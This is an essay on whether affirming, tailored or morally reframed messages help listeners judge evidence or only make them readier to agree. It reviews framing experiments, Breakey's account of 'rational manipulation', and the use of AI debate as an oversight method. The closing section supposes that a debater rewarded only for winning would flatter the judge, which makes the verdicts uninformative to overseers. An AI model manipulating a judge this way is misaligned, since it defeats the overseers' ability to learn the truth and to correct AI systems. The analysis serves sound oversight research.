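People who defend affirming frames on factual questions assume that the frames help listeners weigh evidence better. Experiments in which more people accept a true claim do not confirm this, because a frame that made people accept whatever they heard would have the same result. Researchers also need to test how the frame affects people's acceptance of false claims.

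### A test with true and false claims

Psychologists separate better judgement from readier agreement with a standard method that they also use to study how well people detect faint signals. It uses the hit rate, H, which here is the proportion of true claims that people accept, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the proportion of false claims that they accept.

Imagine that every claim strikes a listener as plausible to some degree. True claims seem more plausible on average, but there is enough variation that some false claims seem more plausible than some true ones. She accepts any claim whose plausibility passes her threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average plausibility of true claims and that of false claims, measured in standard deviations. If plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width for both, then

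d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A listener who accepts true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0, because she can't tell them apart. If she merely lowers her threshold, she accepts more claims of both kinds and her d′ stays the same.

The figures in this table are invented. They compare a plain message with two affirming frames, one that clarifies and one that only flatters.

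| Message | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 30% | 0.253 − (−0.524) | 0.78 |
| Clarifying frame | 75% | 30% | 0.674 − (−0.524) | 1.20 |
| Flattering frame | 75% | 46% | 0.674 − (−0.100) | 0.77 |

The clarifying frame helps people tell true claims from false ones, while the flattering frame makes them more willing to agree but leaves that ability almost unchanged. An experiment that tested only true claims would not reveal this difference, because both frames raise acceptance of those claims from 60% to 75%.

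A defender could object that a listener sometimes needs to agree more readily. Identity-protective cognition may work by raising her threshold for unwelcome claims, in which case lowering it again would remove a bias without changing d′. The objection is fair, so researchers also have to know where a reasonable threshold lies. With the plain message, people wrongly reject 40 true claims in 100 and wrongly accept 30 false ones. A frame that made the two mistakes equally common, with d′ unchanged, would bring each to about 35 in 100. The flattering frame lowers the threshold much further, so that people wrongly reject only 25 true claims but wrongly accept 46 false ones. Researchers could estimate a reasonable threshold by measuring how readily the same people accept equally well-supported claims on a subject where they have nothing to lose.

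Agreeing more readily also makes people more accurate if most of what they hear is true. If 90 of every 100 claims are true, people judge 61 of the 100 correctly with the plain message and about 73 with the flattering frame. But this improvement depends on the speakers' honesty, and it disappears when a judge hears one true answer and one false one, each with the same flattery.

An even better test would vary the quality of the evidence, because a listener can sensibly reject a true claim if the argument for it is bad.

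### The geoengineering experiment

In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested whether people are more open to climate science when it comes with a solution they find congenial. In 2011 they surveyed 1,500 adults in the United States and 1,500 in England, then dropped 171 who finished too quickly to have read the material properly. Everyone read the same article, supposedly from a journal called *Nature Science*. It combined real findings from two scientific papers and reported that carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, so proposed limits on emissions would not prevent flooded coasts and severe droughts.

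Each participant read one of three fictional news stories before the article. In the emissions story, a group of scientists called for stricter limits on carbon dioxide than the United Nations had approved. In the geoengineering story, the same group called for investment in technologies that deliberately alter the environment on a large scale, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air and vessels that spray clouds to make them reflect more sunlight. The control story was about a town that made property developers guarantee the cost of new traffic lights.

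Participants then rated how convincing the article was and how far they agreed that its authors were biased, that computer models like theirs were unreliable, and that policymakers should wait for more studies. Kahan and colleagues combined the answers into a single score. They measured polarization as the difference between the scores expected from a typical egalitarian communitarian, who favours equality and collective responsibility, and a typical hierarchical individualist, who favours traditional authority and private choice. Their regression results imply the following gaps, in standard deviations of the score.

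| Story read before the article | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter limits on emissions | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Traffic lights (control) | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Geoengineering | 1.9 | 0.5 |

People who had read about geoengineering disagreed less about the article than people who had read about emission limits. But Kahan and colleagues note that the geoengineering group still disagreed about as much as the control group. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an uncongenial solution increases disagreement than that a congenial one reduces it. They reply that real life has no control condition, because people usually hear about climate science while also arguing about what to do.

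Compared with those who read the emissions story, hierarchical individualists who read about geoengineering rated the article 0.17 standard deviations higher, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower. This narrowed the gap between the two camps, while average ratings hardly changed. Readers of the geoengineering story were also slightly more worried about climate change than the control group, by 0.13 standard deviations, which counts against the fear that news of a technical solution makes people complacent. But although the camps disagreed less about the article, the gap in their worry about climate change did not vary significantly with the story they read.

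Kahan and colleagues infer from the smaller gap that the geoengineering story led people to engage with the evidence more open-mindedly. That goes beyond their results, because two groups can converge on a mistake. The article reported sound findings, so the hierarchical individualists' ratings improved and the egalitarian communitarians' got worse. The egalitarian communitarians may have been accepting the article too easily and begun to examine it properly, or the geoengineering story may have put them off good evidence. We can't tell which without a flawed article for comparison. A hierarchical individualist who had become more open-minded should still have rejected an article with an obvious error, while one who was merely in a better mood might have accepted it.

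Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the geoengineering news story participants read misdescribed what experts think. The published version of the study, *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015), presents geoengineering as a supplement to limits on emissions, but the story presented it as a replacement. The story called limiting emissions "a wasteful and futile strategy" and said geoengineering would spare consumers and businesses heavy regulatory costs, without suggesting that it might not work.

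Skuce says that even enthusiasts for geoengineering don't talk like this. The US National Academy of Sciences had estimated that capturing carbon dioxide from the air would cost between $400 and $1,000 a tonne, much more than people generally expect to pay to cut emissions. Reflecting sunlight would be far cheaper, but countries would have to agree on who controlled it. David Keith, a leading advocate, calls it "a brutally ugly technical fix". Skuce guessed that hierarchical individualists would have been less keen if they had known that geoengineering might require carbon taxes, global governance and trust in a very complex climate model. He also cited a poll in which people who rejected global warming overwhelmingly thought that adding materials to the atmosphere would do more harm than good.

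If Skuce is right, the experiment tested something closer to the selective message than to the affirming one. It still supports the theory that people judge climate science partly by the solutions they associate with it. But it doesn't show that affirmation works when the content is true, which is the evidence needed to defend affirmation limited to true content. The emissions story was unrealistic too. Skuce noticed that, presumably by mistake, it called for a carbon dioxide level of 175 parts per million, which would return the planet to the depths of an ice age. The main result therefore comes from comparing two stories that both misrepresented the options.

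The Cultural Cognition Project's experiment with nuclear power is less open to Skuce's objection, because nuclear power is an established technology. But its participants also all read the same information about climate change, so the experiment cannot show whether the congenial solution would have increased acceptance of a false claim just as much.

Self-affirmation might avoid the problem of describing solutions accurately. In this technique, a person first thinks or writes about something she values, such as her family, which need not be connected to the disputed claim. In theory, someone who feels secure about herself has less need to defend her beliefs. Kahan and colleagues, citing work by Geoffrey Cohen, David Sherman and others, suggest that further techniques could reduce the anxiety behind identity-protective cognition, but they did not test self-affirmation. As with other kinds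 of affirmation, only a person's reaction to weak arguments would show whether feeling secure makes her examine arguments more fairly or just makes her more agreeable.

### Experiments on moral reframing

Moral reframing has produced larger effects than most climate messages do. In one of several experiments Feinberg and Willer published in 2015, Americans read a case for universal health care that appealed either to fairness or to purity. The purity version warned that a lack of insurance meant more unclean and infected Americans. Fairly conservative readers supported Barack Obama's health care law 0.38 points more on a five-point scale when they read the purity version. In another experiment, fairly liberal readers supported military spending 0.52 points more when an article described the military as a way out of poverty than when it praised national strength and unity.

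In the same-sex marriage example, an argument that same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans raised conservatives' support by 0.58 points compared with an argument about equal treatment, and by 0.52 compared with an article on the history of skiing. The patriotic argument therefore seems to have persuaded people. Without the skiing article, the result might just have reflected conservatives' irritation at the equality argument.

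Voelkel and Feinberg (2017), in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, tested the method on voters before the 2016 American presidential election. Conservatives who read that Donald Trump had been disloyal to his country, for instance by dodging the draft during the Vietnam War, put their likelihood of voting for him at 56 out of 100 on average. Those who read that he treated Muslims unfairly put it at 75. Liberals put their likelihood of voting for Hillary Clinton at an average of 63 after reading criticism of her fairness, which mentioned her paid speeches to Wall Street banks, and 76 after reading criticism of her loyalty.

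These differences amount to about half a standard deviation for Trump and a little over a third for Clinton, which is a lot for a short message. But the Trump experiment included only 85 conservatives, and neither experiment had a group that read a neutral message. The Clinton results were less consistent, because criticism of her fairness made liberals no less willing to accept her as president. Voelkel and Feinberg asked people how they intended to vote but did not check how they voted.

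More recent work gives reason to doubt that the argument has to fit the listener's politics so closely. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) asked people for their opinions on nine issues and asked again about a week later. Before answering the second time, some participants read arguments from care and fairness, others read arguments from loyalty, authority and purity, and a control group read none. The 375 people in the final sample gave their opinions on a scale from −100 to 100. Compared with the control group, conservatives moved towards the stated position by about 8 points after arguments from loyalty, authority and purity, and by about 9 after arguments from care and fairness, both around half a standard deviation. Liberals moved by about 9 points after arguments from care and fairness but did not respond detectably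 to the others.

So someone addressing conservatives may not need distinctively conservative arguments. Consistent with this, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues found in three experiments with 3,455 people that most liberals and most conservatives had the same top moral value, care and compassion. Matching climate messages to each person's top value helped modestly.

Estimates of how much tailoring can achieve vary across meta-analyses. One, covering 604 experiments on matching messages to people's characteristics, found a correlation of about 0.20, equivalent to roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Another, covering 76 experiments on climate attitudes in the United States with about 76,000 participants, found an average effect of only 0.08 standard deviations. The climate effect did not vary significantly with the type of message or the participants' politics. The two figures are not directly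 comparable, since matched messages can concern anything from political values to personal goals. But the smaller figure is probably the better guide for a speaker with a climate message, and it fits the small effects that Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues found with the most-cited climate strategies.

Some evidence comes from outside short surveys. In a field experiment that Kalla and colleagues (2022) report in *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, canvassers fitted their arguments about abortion to the moral values each person expressed. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, report that these conversations increased support for abortion. They also report that in *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023), conservatives who watched videos appealing to loyalty to America and personal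 liberty held fewer anti-mask beliefs, and the effect lasted at least a week.

But Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla also list at least five studies in which moral reframing failed or worked only in part. In one, it worked only when it appealed to traditionally conservative values. Feinberg and Willer suggest that some of the messages failed because they were badly made, and either did not stir the right moral emotions or did not sound right to the audience. That may be true, but it is easy to say after a message has failed, and would be more convincing if researchers could identify the good messages in advance. FORRT also lists a failed replication of the patriotic conservation appeals, which is another reason for caution.

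Even when a moral argument persuades people, it may leave them less open-minded. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments with 4,756 American adults, who read arguments against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral and non-moral arguments both persuaded people. The non-moral arguments made people see the issue in less moral terms, while the moral ones made them see it in more moral terms, which could make them less willing to compromise. If affirmation is supposed to help people consider evidence calmly, appealing to their deepest values may be a poor way to do it.

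These experiments measured whether people moved towards the speaker's position, and none compared true claims with false ones. Many of the positions were about policies or candidates, where there may be no correct answer. But the reasons people accept for supporting a policy can be true or false. In the experiment on military spending, the article about escaping poverty also made liberals more inclined to believe that the military reduces inequality, by 0.63 points out of five, which seems to be why they became more willing to fund it. Feinberg and Willer did not examine whether that belief was correct, and an equally well-written article with a false premise might have worked just as well.

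### Accuracy when the right answer is unwelcome

Experiments on identity-protective cognition come closer to the test, because some of them vary which answer is correct. Kahan and others gave people a table of results from an imaginary study and asked what the results showed. The tables were easy to misread. In an invented example, crime fell in 225 of the 300 cities that adopted a policy and in 105 of the 125 that did not. Someone who compares 225 with 105 will think the policy worked. But crime fell in 75% of the cities with the policy and 84% of those without it, so the table counts against the policy.

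Kahan and his colleagues found that people read a table of data about gun control more accurately when the correct answer suited their politics. People who were good with numbers lost their advantage when the correct answer was unwelcome. Much of the evidence that skilled reasoners are more biased comes from this experiment. One independent team replicated the finding in Australia, but six others failed to and three had mixed results. Kahan's team replied that a proper test needed a large, representative American sample.

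In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested 2,355 Americans, twice as many as in the original experiment. One of the original researchers had agreed that the sample was representative enough. Each participant read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The difference was still 8.1 points after Stagnaro and colleagues allowed for what participants already believed about the policy's effects.

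People who were better with numbers were more accurate, by almost the same margin whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, the bias appeared smaller among the more numerate, though that difference was not statistically clear. Numerical ability therefore improved sensitivity, while politics mostly affected which answer people tended to give. Someone inclined to answer that gun control works will be right more often when the table shows that it does and wrong more often when it shows the opposite.

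The bias does not appear on every political subject. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 1,114 Americans read tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other aspects of the pandemic. There was no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how accurately they read them. A speaker who affirms a listener's identity may therefore be trying to correct a bias that the listener doesn't have.

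Stagnaro and colleagues could compare correct and incorrect answers but did not test an affirming frame, and the framing experiments did not include false claims. A new experiment could combine the two by showing gun owners tables about gun control, after half of them had read a true statement that some measures against gun crime leave lawful owners alone. If that half were better than the others at reading tables in which gun control worked, and no worse at reading tables in which it failed, the statement would have improved their judgement. If they were more likely to say that gun control worked whatever the table showed, it would only have made them readier to agree. Kahan's observation that people accept misinformation more easily when it affirms their identity suggests that affirmation would make false claims more persuasive, but it doesn't show whether true claims would gain more.

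A different kind of help has already reduced bias in a test of this kind. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025), participants read tables about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. They were again more accurate when the correct answer suited their ideology. They then saw the same table again with some help. Written instructions for the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding percentages to the table reduced it substantially. The small effect of the instructions suggests that a second look alone does not explain the larger reduction.

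Adding percentages is not manipulative, so a speaker who wants a fair hearing has good reason to try it before appealing to the listener's identity. It will not always be enough, since the judge in the climate example can understand "97%" and may still take it as an insult.

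## Omission, disclosure and what the listener expects

A message can help a listener judge the evidence better and still leave out something she would have wanted to know. The speaker may see no harm in not mentioning limits on emissions, because the conclusion is true and mentioning them would only put her off.

### Rational manipulation

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this kind of arguing rational manipulation. He imagines two people discussing abortion. One is strongly pro-choice and knows some facts about fetal development that the other would probably take as a reason to be wary of her position. She thinks he would be mistaken, so she deliberately avoids mentioning them. Everything she tells him is accurate and relevant, and he agreed to have the discussion, but Breakey thinks she wrongs him. His definition has five conditions:

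1. Persuasive aim: the speaker wants to persuade the listener of a thesis.
2. Sincere thesis: the speaker believes that the thesis is true and rationally justifiable.
3. Misleading evidence: the speaker knows some true information that the listener might take as important evidence against the thesis.
4. Deliberate suppression: the speaker chooses not to mention it, for fear that it would mislead the listener into rejecting the thesis.
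5. Innocent expectations: the listener has no compelling reason to expect the speaker to keep quiet about it.

Breakey exempts speakers who merely give some points more prominence than others or frame the argument around the points they find most telling. Time is limited, and something has to come first. But a speaker who puts an awkward fact in the fine print so that people will miss it is still suppressing it. Lack of time also becomes a weaker excuse the longer the conversation goes on.

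The affirming message is therefore not rational manipulation. It emphasizes the responses the judge will like, but it also mentions limits on emissions. The speaker who sends the selective message can't blame lack of space, because mentioning the limits would have taken only a few words.

The selective message fits the definition less neatly than the abortion example does. The prospect of limits on emissions isn't evidence about what is warming the planet, though Breakey's broad definition of evidence includes anything the speaker can expect the listener to find relevant. The speaker could also point out that the judge has surely heard of such limits, since she fears regulation. Breakey accepts that leaving something out is not plausibly manipulation when the speaker knows the listener already knows it. But the judge may not know that limits are still being considered alongside nuclear power,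 and a list of responses that omits them suggests that they aren't.

The definition can also cover the group-cue message. Suppose the speaker knows how few people on the judge's side of politics accept the claim, and doesn't mention it because the judge would take it as a reason to doubt the science. The speaker then meets the first four conditions. The reworded message, however, hides nothing in this sense, because the judge can work out 97.1% from 2.9%. Breakey grants that this kind of framing may still be wrong for other reasons, such as paternalism.

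### Consent and autonomy

Breakey gives three grounds for considering rational manipulation wrong, one of which is consent. Persuaders usually present themselves as frank and well informed, because this makes their case more convincing, and the listener hears them out on that understanding. She naturally wants to weigh everything she would consider relevant before deciding, so we can't assume she has agreed to let them choose what she hears.

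Another ground is epistemic autonomy, or respect for a person's ability to think things through. The rational manipulator expects the listener to reason badly and quietly arranges the evidence so that the bad reasoning won't matter. The resulting belief is true but fragile, because if the judge later finds out about the limits on emissions, she may abandon it and stop trusting the speaker. She also misses the chance to raise her objection, hear the reply and learn from it, and the speaker never finds out whether the objection was a good one.

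The remaining ground is personal autonomy. Even someone who reasons much better than you has no right to run your life, and when someone else has engineered your beliefs, the choices you base on them are less your own. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who defends some interference with people's inquiries for their own good, objects that true beliefs often matter only as a means to something else, such as safe medicines or correct verdicts. Breakey replies that this depends on whether the person values thinking for herself, and he thinks people do. He concedes that jurors and drug researchers may care enough about getting the answer right to accept restrictions on the evidence. The judge in the climate example might too, but unlike jurors, who know about the restrictions, she doesn't know what the speaker has left out.

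The philosopher Stephen John argues that experts may hide how science works when this serves people's interest in having accurate beliefs. He says most people have an idealised picture of science, so they wrongly doubt sound results when they learn about normal practices such as excluding some data sets. His example is "climategate", the controversy over climate researchers' leaked emails. Breakey objects that John treats people's beliefs as instruments. Lawyers also withhold information, but they do so under public rules, while John's scientists would do so secretly. John himself observes that secrecy can reinforce the idealised picture, making the same mistake more likely next time. Breakey allows that suppressing evidence might be justified in rare, urgent, high-stakes cases.

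### What the listener expects

Because of the fifth condition, the same omission can be manipulation in one setting and not in another. A listener who knows she is hearing one side can look elsewhere for the other or refuse to listen. Breakey describes four ways she might know. Someone may tell her, as courts tell jurors that the rules exclude certain evidence about a defendant's past. The speaker may have an obvious duty to persuade, like a politician or a salesperson. The argument may be so hostile that nobody would expect help from an opponent. Or the speaker's expertise may make clear what won't come up, since nobody expects a science teacher to raise conspiracy theories.

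Breakey chose the word "compelling" because expectations are often unclear. A newspaper columnist with strong opinions is free to discuss objections, and fair-minded columnists do. A doctor who recommends a treatment can reasonably concentrate on the science, but she also needs the patient's informed consent, so the patient may expect to hear about anything he would find relevant. If your best friend sells cars, you may expect more frankness than other customers get. Speakers in these positions may think they are obviously giving only one side, while their listeners have good reason to think otherwise.

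The selective message would therefore not count as manipulation if the speaker introduced himself as a lobbyist for the nuclear industry. But disclosure helps a listener less if they can't act on it. A judge with no other source of information may know that something is missing without knowing what, which is also a worry about AI debate.

In *Pitfalls in the communication about CO2 capture and storage*, de Vries (2014, Leiden University) tested how audiences react to one-sidedness. In one experiment, 120 students each read one of five versions of an article about capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, presented as coming from the Dutch national news agency. One version reported only that the technology helps to combat global warming, and another only that leaks could acidify groundwater. Two others gave both sides but stressed one, and the fifth gave them equal weight. The students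 rated how biased, partial and one-sided they found the article and how much they thought it withheld information. De Vries averaged these ratings into a perceived manipulation score from 1 to 7.

The balanced article scored 3.8 and the other four scored between 4.9 and 5.2. Articles that stressed one side scored about as high as those that left the other side out. This seems to count against Breakey's distinction between emphasis and omission, but students who read only one side had no way of telling what was missing, and they might have judged those articles more harshly if someone had told them afterwards. The score also measures perceived bias more than manipulation, because no question asked students whether they felt manipulated.

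In the other experiment, 139 students read either a balanced article or one that gave both sides but stressed the advantages. Some thought the news agency had written it, and others thought it came from an oil and gas company that invested in the technology. They also rated how legitimate the article's approach was, from 1 to 9. The figures for the balanced article are averages across two versions that gave the same points in a different order.

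| Source and article | Perceived manipulation (1–7) | Legitimacy (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| News agency, balanced | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| News agency, stressing advantages | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Oil and gas company, balanced | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Oil and gas company, stressing advantages | 4.9 | 5.7 |

Students noticed the slant whether the company or the news agency had written the article, but it clearly reduced perceived legitimacy only for the agency. De Vries concludes that people object to slant when they expect balance, which fits Breakey's fifth condition. But students found the slanted article about equally legitimate from either source, so they don't seem to have excused the company's slant because they expected it. They may instead have given the agency more credit for being balanced.

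### The sunlight test

Breakey writes that rational manipulation fails a "sunlight test", because it can't work if the listener understands and consents to it. Unlike Dowding and Oprea's question about embarrassment, this test doesn't depend on whether the speaker feels shame.

The sunlight test works particularly well for omissions, because explaining an omission usually means supplying the missing fact. For example, the speaker can't admit to leaving out limits on emissions without telling the judge about them. The test is less reliable for framing, since an innocent frame may fail it and a manipulative one may pass.

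Suppose a teacher starts with an easy question to calm a nervous pupil. If she tells him why she chose it, he may be too embarrassed to answer. A speaker who explains that nuclear power was included to make climate science less threatening could embarrass the judge in the same way, and Marshall would call some versions of that explanation uncivil.

There is evidence that disclosure can weaken self-affirmation, a technique in which people think or write about something they value before evaluating information. In one experiment in *Affirmed Yet Unaware* (Sherman, Cohen and colleagues, 2009), participants evaluated information that threatened their group identity, and the technique had less effect on those who had learned that its purpose was to boost self-esteem. In another, on personal health risks, it had less effect on participants who had merely heard that the exercise might affect their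 evaluations.

Sherman and colleagues suggest that this happens because people correct for influences they notice, rather than because of embarrassment. For example, people in a telephone survey reported being happier on sunny days than on cloudy ones, but the difference disappeared if they had first described the weather. Such corrections aren't always improvements. If writing about her family makes a woman less defensive, and she corrects for this by becoming more guarded, she may judge the evidence less well than if she hadn't known about the influence.

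One could instead ask whether the listener would approve of the method afterwards. The philosopher David Godden proposes a similar test for paternalistic interference with what people know. He says it should leave them better able to reason, so that they can later understand and endorse it. The pupil may well thank his teacher one day, but approval is weaker evidence when the method itself may have produced it. A listener who has come to agree with a speaker will probably be more forgiving about how the speaker persuaded them.

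Disclosure can also leave an objectionable influence intact, as guilt trips show. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested warnings on political advertisements that suited the reader's personality. They chose participants who were especially high or low in the personality trait openness to experience and showed them the text of real Facebook advertisements. In each of three studies, participants rated five advertisements that didn't suit them, five that did, and five that did and carried a warning. In the later studies, the warning said that the advertisement seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

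On a five-point scale, people rated the advertisements that suited them 0.15 to 0.22 points more persuasive than the others, and the warning lowered those ratings by only 0.03 to 0.06 points. Carrella and colleagues consider the reductions too small to matter in practice, although in one study the warning removed more than a third of the advantage. They did not measure whether the advertisements changed anyone's mind, and they matched the advertisements to personality instead of values.

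The participants had also supplied the personality information themselves, which may have made the targeting seem more acceptable. The Intercept (2018) describes an experiment at Harvard Business School in which people saw identical advertisements with different explanations of why they were seeing them. Advertisements tend to be less effective when people learn that a company has tracked them across other websites or inferred things about them. The effect of disclosure therefore seems to depend on what is disclosed.

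An influence that survives disclosure may also be innocent, since a reader can learn that someone wrote an advertisement to suit her and reasonably go on liking it. It is more useful to ask why disclosure stops a method from working than whether it does. The selective message fails because the judge learns something she considers relevant, while the teacher's method fails because the explanation embarrasses the pupil, which gives him no reason to reject the lesson.

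### How speakers feel about borrowing values

Speakers can have misgivings about tailored messages too. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals who were concerned about the environment to imagine running a workshop for more conservative people in their area. They could open with an environmental message in liberal language, which mentioned poor communities and greedy corporations, or one that appealed to national pride and other values associated with conservatives. Most (73%) chose the conservative message. In an earlier study by Feinberg and Willer, fewer than 10% of people who were asked to write their own arguments for political opponents appealed to the opponents' values. Moral reframing may be rare because people don't think of it rather than because they object to it.

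Participants who chose the conservative message tended to do so because they thought it would be more effective, while those who rejected it cared more about being true to their own beliefs. One thought it might work better in some communities but found it "too disingenuous" to use. Even those who chose it rated their positive feelings, such as sincerity, slightly lower for it (3.09 out of five) than for the liberal message (3.27). They rated negative feelings, such as dishonesty, close to the bottom of the scale for both.

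Their comments also show that participants chose the same message for different reasons. One shared the values in the conservative message despite not being a conservative. Others wanted to avoid the phrase "greedy corporations" because it might antagonise the audience. Another chose the conservative message out of contempt, believing that conservatives don't care about the poor. If manipulation depends on the speaker's reasons, the same message could be manipulative from one of these participants and not from another.

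The study may overestimate how many people would use such a message, because the participants only imagined the workshop and were told that the goal was to persuade. No conservatives took part, so we don't know what the audience would have thought of a speaker who chose the message for any of these reasons.

### Costs that appear later

Someone who accepts a conclusion because of a borrowed value will go on applying that value and may reach other conclusions that the speaker rejects. The philosopher Friderike Spang discusses this problem in *Should Vegan Advocacy Meet People Where They Are?* (Blog of the APA, 2026). Many people who care about animals also eat them, and because this conflict is unpleasant, they tend to shut out arguments about animal suffering. Vegans who want to persuade them may therefore talk about the climate or health instead.

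Spang points out that these reasons can later lead away from veganism. Someone who gives up animal products for the environment may still buy leather if it does less environmental damage than synthetics, and would have less reason to avoid beef if new technology greatly reduced methane emissions from cows. Someone who gave up meat for his health might return to it if a new medicine removed the risks. *Why Health-Based Vegan Advocacy May Harm More Animals Than It Saves*, a paper in *Food Ethics*, raises a more immediate problem. People who follow health advice may replace beef and pork with chicken, and more animals die for the same amount of meat because chickens are so much smaller.

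Omitting animals may also affect how people think about them. Spang (2025) argues in *Tailoring to the Audience* that such messages can treat animals as mere means to human ends and help preserve their status as property. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla mention a similar worry about moral reframing, that appeals to conservative values may activate a listener's wider conservative outlook and make progressive policies harder to promote.

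A vegan who keeps quiet about animal suffering isn't a rational manipulator in Breakey's sense, because the suffering is another reason for veganism, not evidence against it. But a vegan might be one if they claim that concern for the environment requires giving up all animal products and deliberately don't mention leather, or if they recommend veganism for health reasons and hide the weaknesses of nutrition research, such as its reliance on self-reported diets.

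The later harm is mainly to the speaker's cause, or to the animals, and it doesn't show that the speaker wronged the listener. Someone who buys leather for environmental reasons has taken the argument seriously and is applying it for herself. An advocate who resents this was relying on her to stop thinking once she had reached the conclusion the advocate wanted.

The judge in the climate example might do the same with a policy argument. If she supports a carbon tax because it interferes with business less than regulation does, she may later oppose raising it. Her belief about the cause of warming is different, because free enterprise was never a premise for it. If the remark about nuclear power only helped her look at the evidence, she should still hold that belief after learning that reactors are too expensive. If she accepted the science because she liked the solution, the same news could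 make her doubt it again.

Speakers might reduce these drawbacks by giving their own reason as well as the one chosen to appeal to the listener. A vegan talking to someone who cares more about the climate could explain that she gave up meat for the animals' sake and then make the environmental case. That would be more candid and would keep some attention on the animals. But it could also provoke the discomfort she was trying to avoid, and Spang says she doesn't know which strategy is best.

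## What an honest AI debater may do

An honest AI debater, as meant here, defends the true answer and makes no false statements. The judge knows that each side wants to win, and she hears from both. Someone arguing with a friend about climate change has neither protection, so the debater might be free to frame claims in ways that would be wrong between friends. But unlike most conversations, a debate produces a verdict that overseers may use to train AI systems, or to decide which answer to act on. They need that verdict to depend on the evidence, which also affects what the debater may do.

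### Why debate might permit more

A judge who knows that the debaters are advocates expects them to leave things out. On Breakey's account, the selective message might therefore be rational manipulation in ordinary conversation but not in a debate.

This defence covers only what the judge knows about the debaters. She may know that they are advocates without knowing that they have read a profile of her. In one part of the study by Rahman and colleagues, the debaters received the judge's age, income, religion and politics, along with answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. The judges in that part were AI systems playing the roles of real people, but a human judge would be unlikely to expect such a profile unless someone told her.

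The opponent also helps protect the judge, because it gains by supplying whatever the other side left out. If one debater mentions only nuclear power and private innovation, the other can point out that limits on emissions are also possible. These corrections don't always help the judge, though. Suppose the honest debater uses the group cue, and its opponent replies that most people on the judge's side of politics reject the claim. The reply corrects a misleading impression but also gives her another bad reason to reject a true claim.

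The opponent also needs to know more than the judge does. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helps an AI judge only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Another argument for allowing affirming frames is fairness. When the judge's identity favours the false answer, the debater defending that answer doesn't have to mention the judge's identity to benefit from it, so a ban on affirming frames would handicap only the honest side. The usual replies are that the opponent can appeal to identity too, and that overseers learn little about the truth from a win owed to the frame.

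### What the verdict tells overseers

An invented example shows how much these replies matter. It uses log-odds, a convenient scale for adding up influences on a belief. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A total of zero means 50%, and this formula converts any other total into a probability:

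probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Suppose the evidence in the debate contributes +1.0 towards believing that humans are the main cause of recent warming. On its own, this would lead the judge to give the claim a probability of 73%. But her identity contributes −1.5, which makes the total −0.5, so she gives the claim a probability of about 38% and reaches the wrong verdict. If the honest debater's affirming message halves the pull of her identity, the total becomes 1.0 − 0.75 = +0.25, so she gives the claim a probability of 56% and reaches the right verdict.

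The opponent can then reply by dwelling on the limits on emissions, which the affirming message itself mentions. If this restores the full pull of her identity, she returns to 38% and the affirmation has achieved nothing, even though neither debater has said anything false. Permission to affirm helps the honest debater only if removing a threat to someone's identity is easier than restoring the threat.

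Overseers also need to know whether different evidence would have changed the verdict. The next table repeats the calculation for equally strong evidence against the claim. It adds a flattering frame, which turns the judge's identity into a reason to agree.

| Frame | Pull of identity | Belief if the evidence supports the claim (+1.0) | Belief if the evidence opposes it (−1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
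| Plain | −1.5 | 38% | 8% |
| Affirming | −0.75 | 56% | 15% |
| Flattering | +1.5 | 92% | 62% |

Whatever the evidence, she rejects the claim when the message is plain and accepts it when the message is flattering. Her verdict depends on the evidence only when the debater uses the affirming frame. Overseers therefore learn nothing about the truth from a win caused by flattery or a loss caused by identity. A dishonest debater could also use the affirming frame, but here it would only raise her belief in a false claim from 8% to 15%.

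These results depend on the numbers. If the evidence were worth 2.0 instead of 1.0, the plain message would also produce the right verdict in both cases, without any affirmation. The example also assumes that the affirming frame only weakens the pull of identity. A debater whose training rewards only winning has no incentive to limit the frame to that, because flattery wins more often.

### Experiments on judges with prior beliefs

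Rahman and colleagues tested debate on people who disagreed about COVID-19. Half of their 68 American judges held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne viruses than surgical masks. They gave an initial verdict, read three rounds of argument between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, asking questions along the way, and then gave a final verdict. In other sessions, called consultancy, they heard from a single copy.

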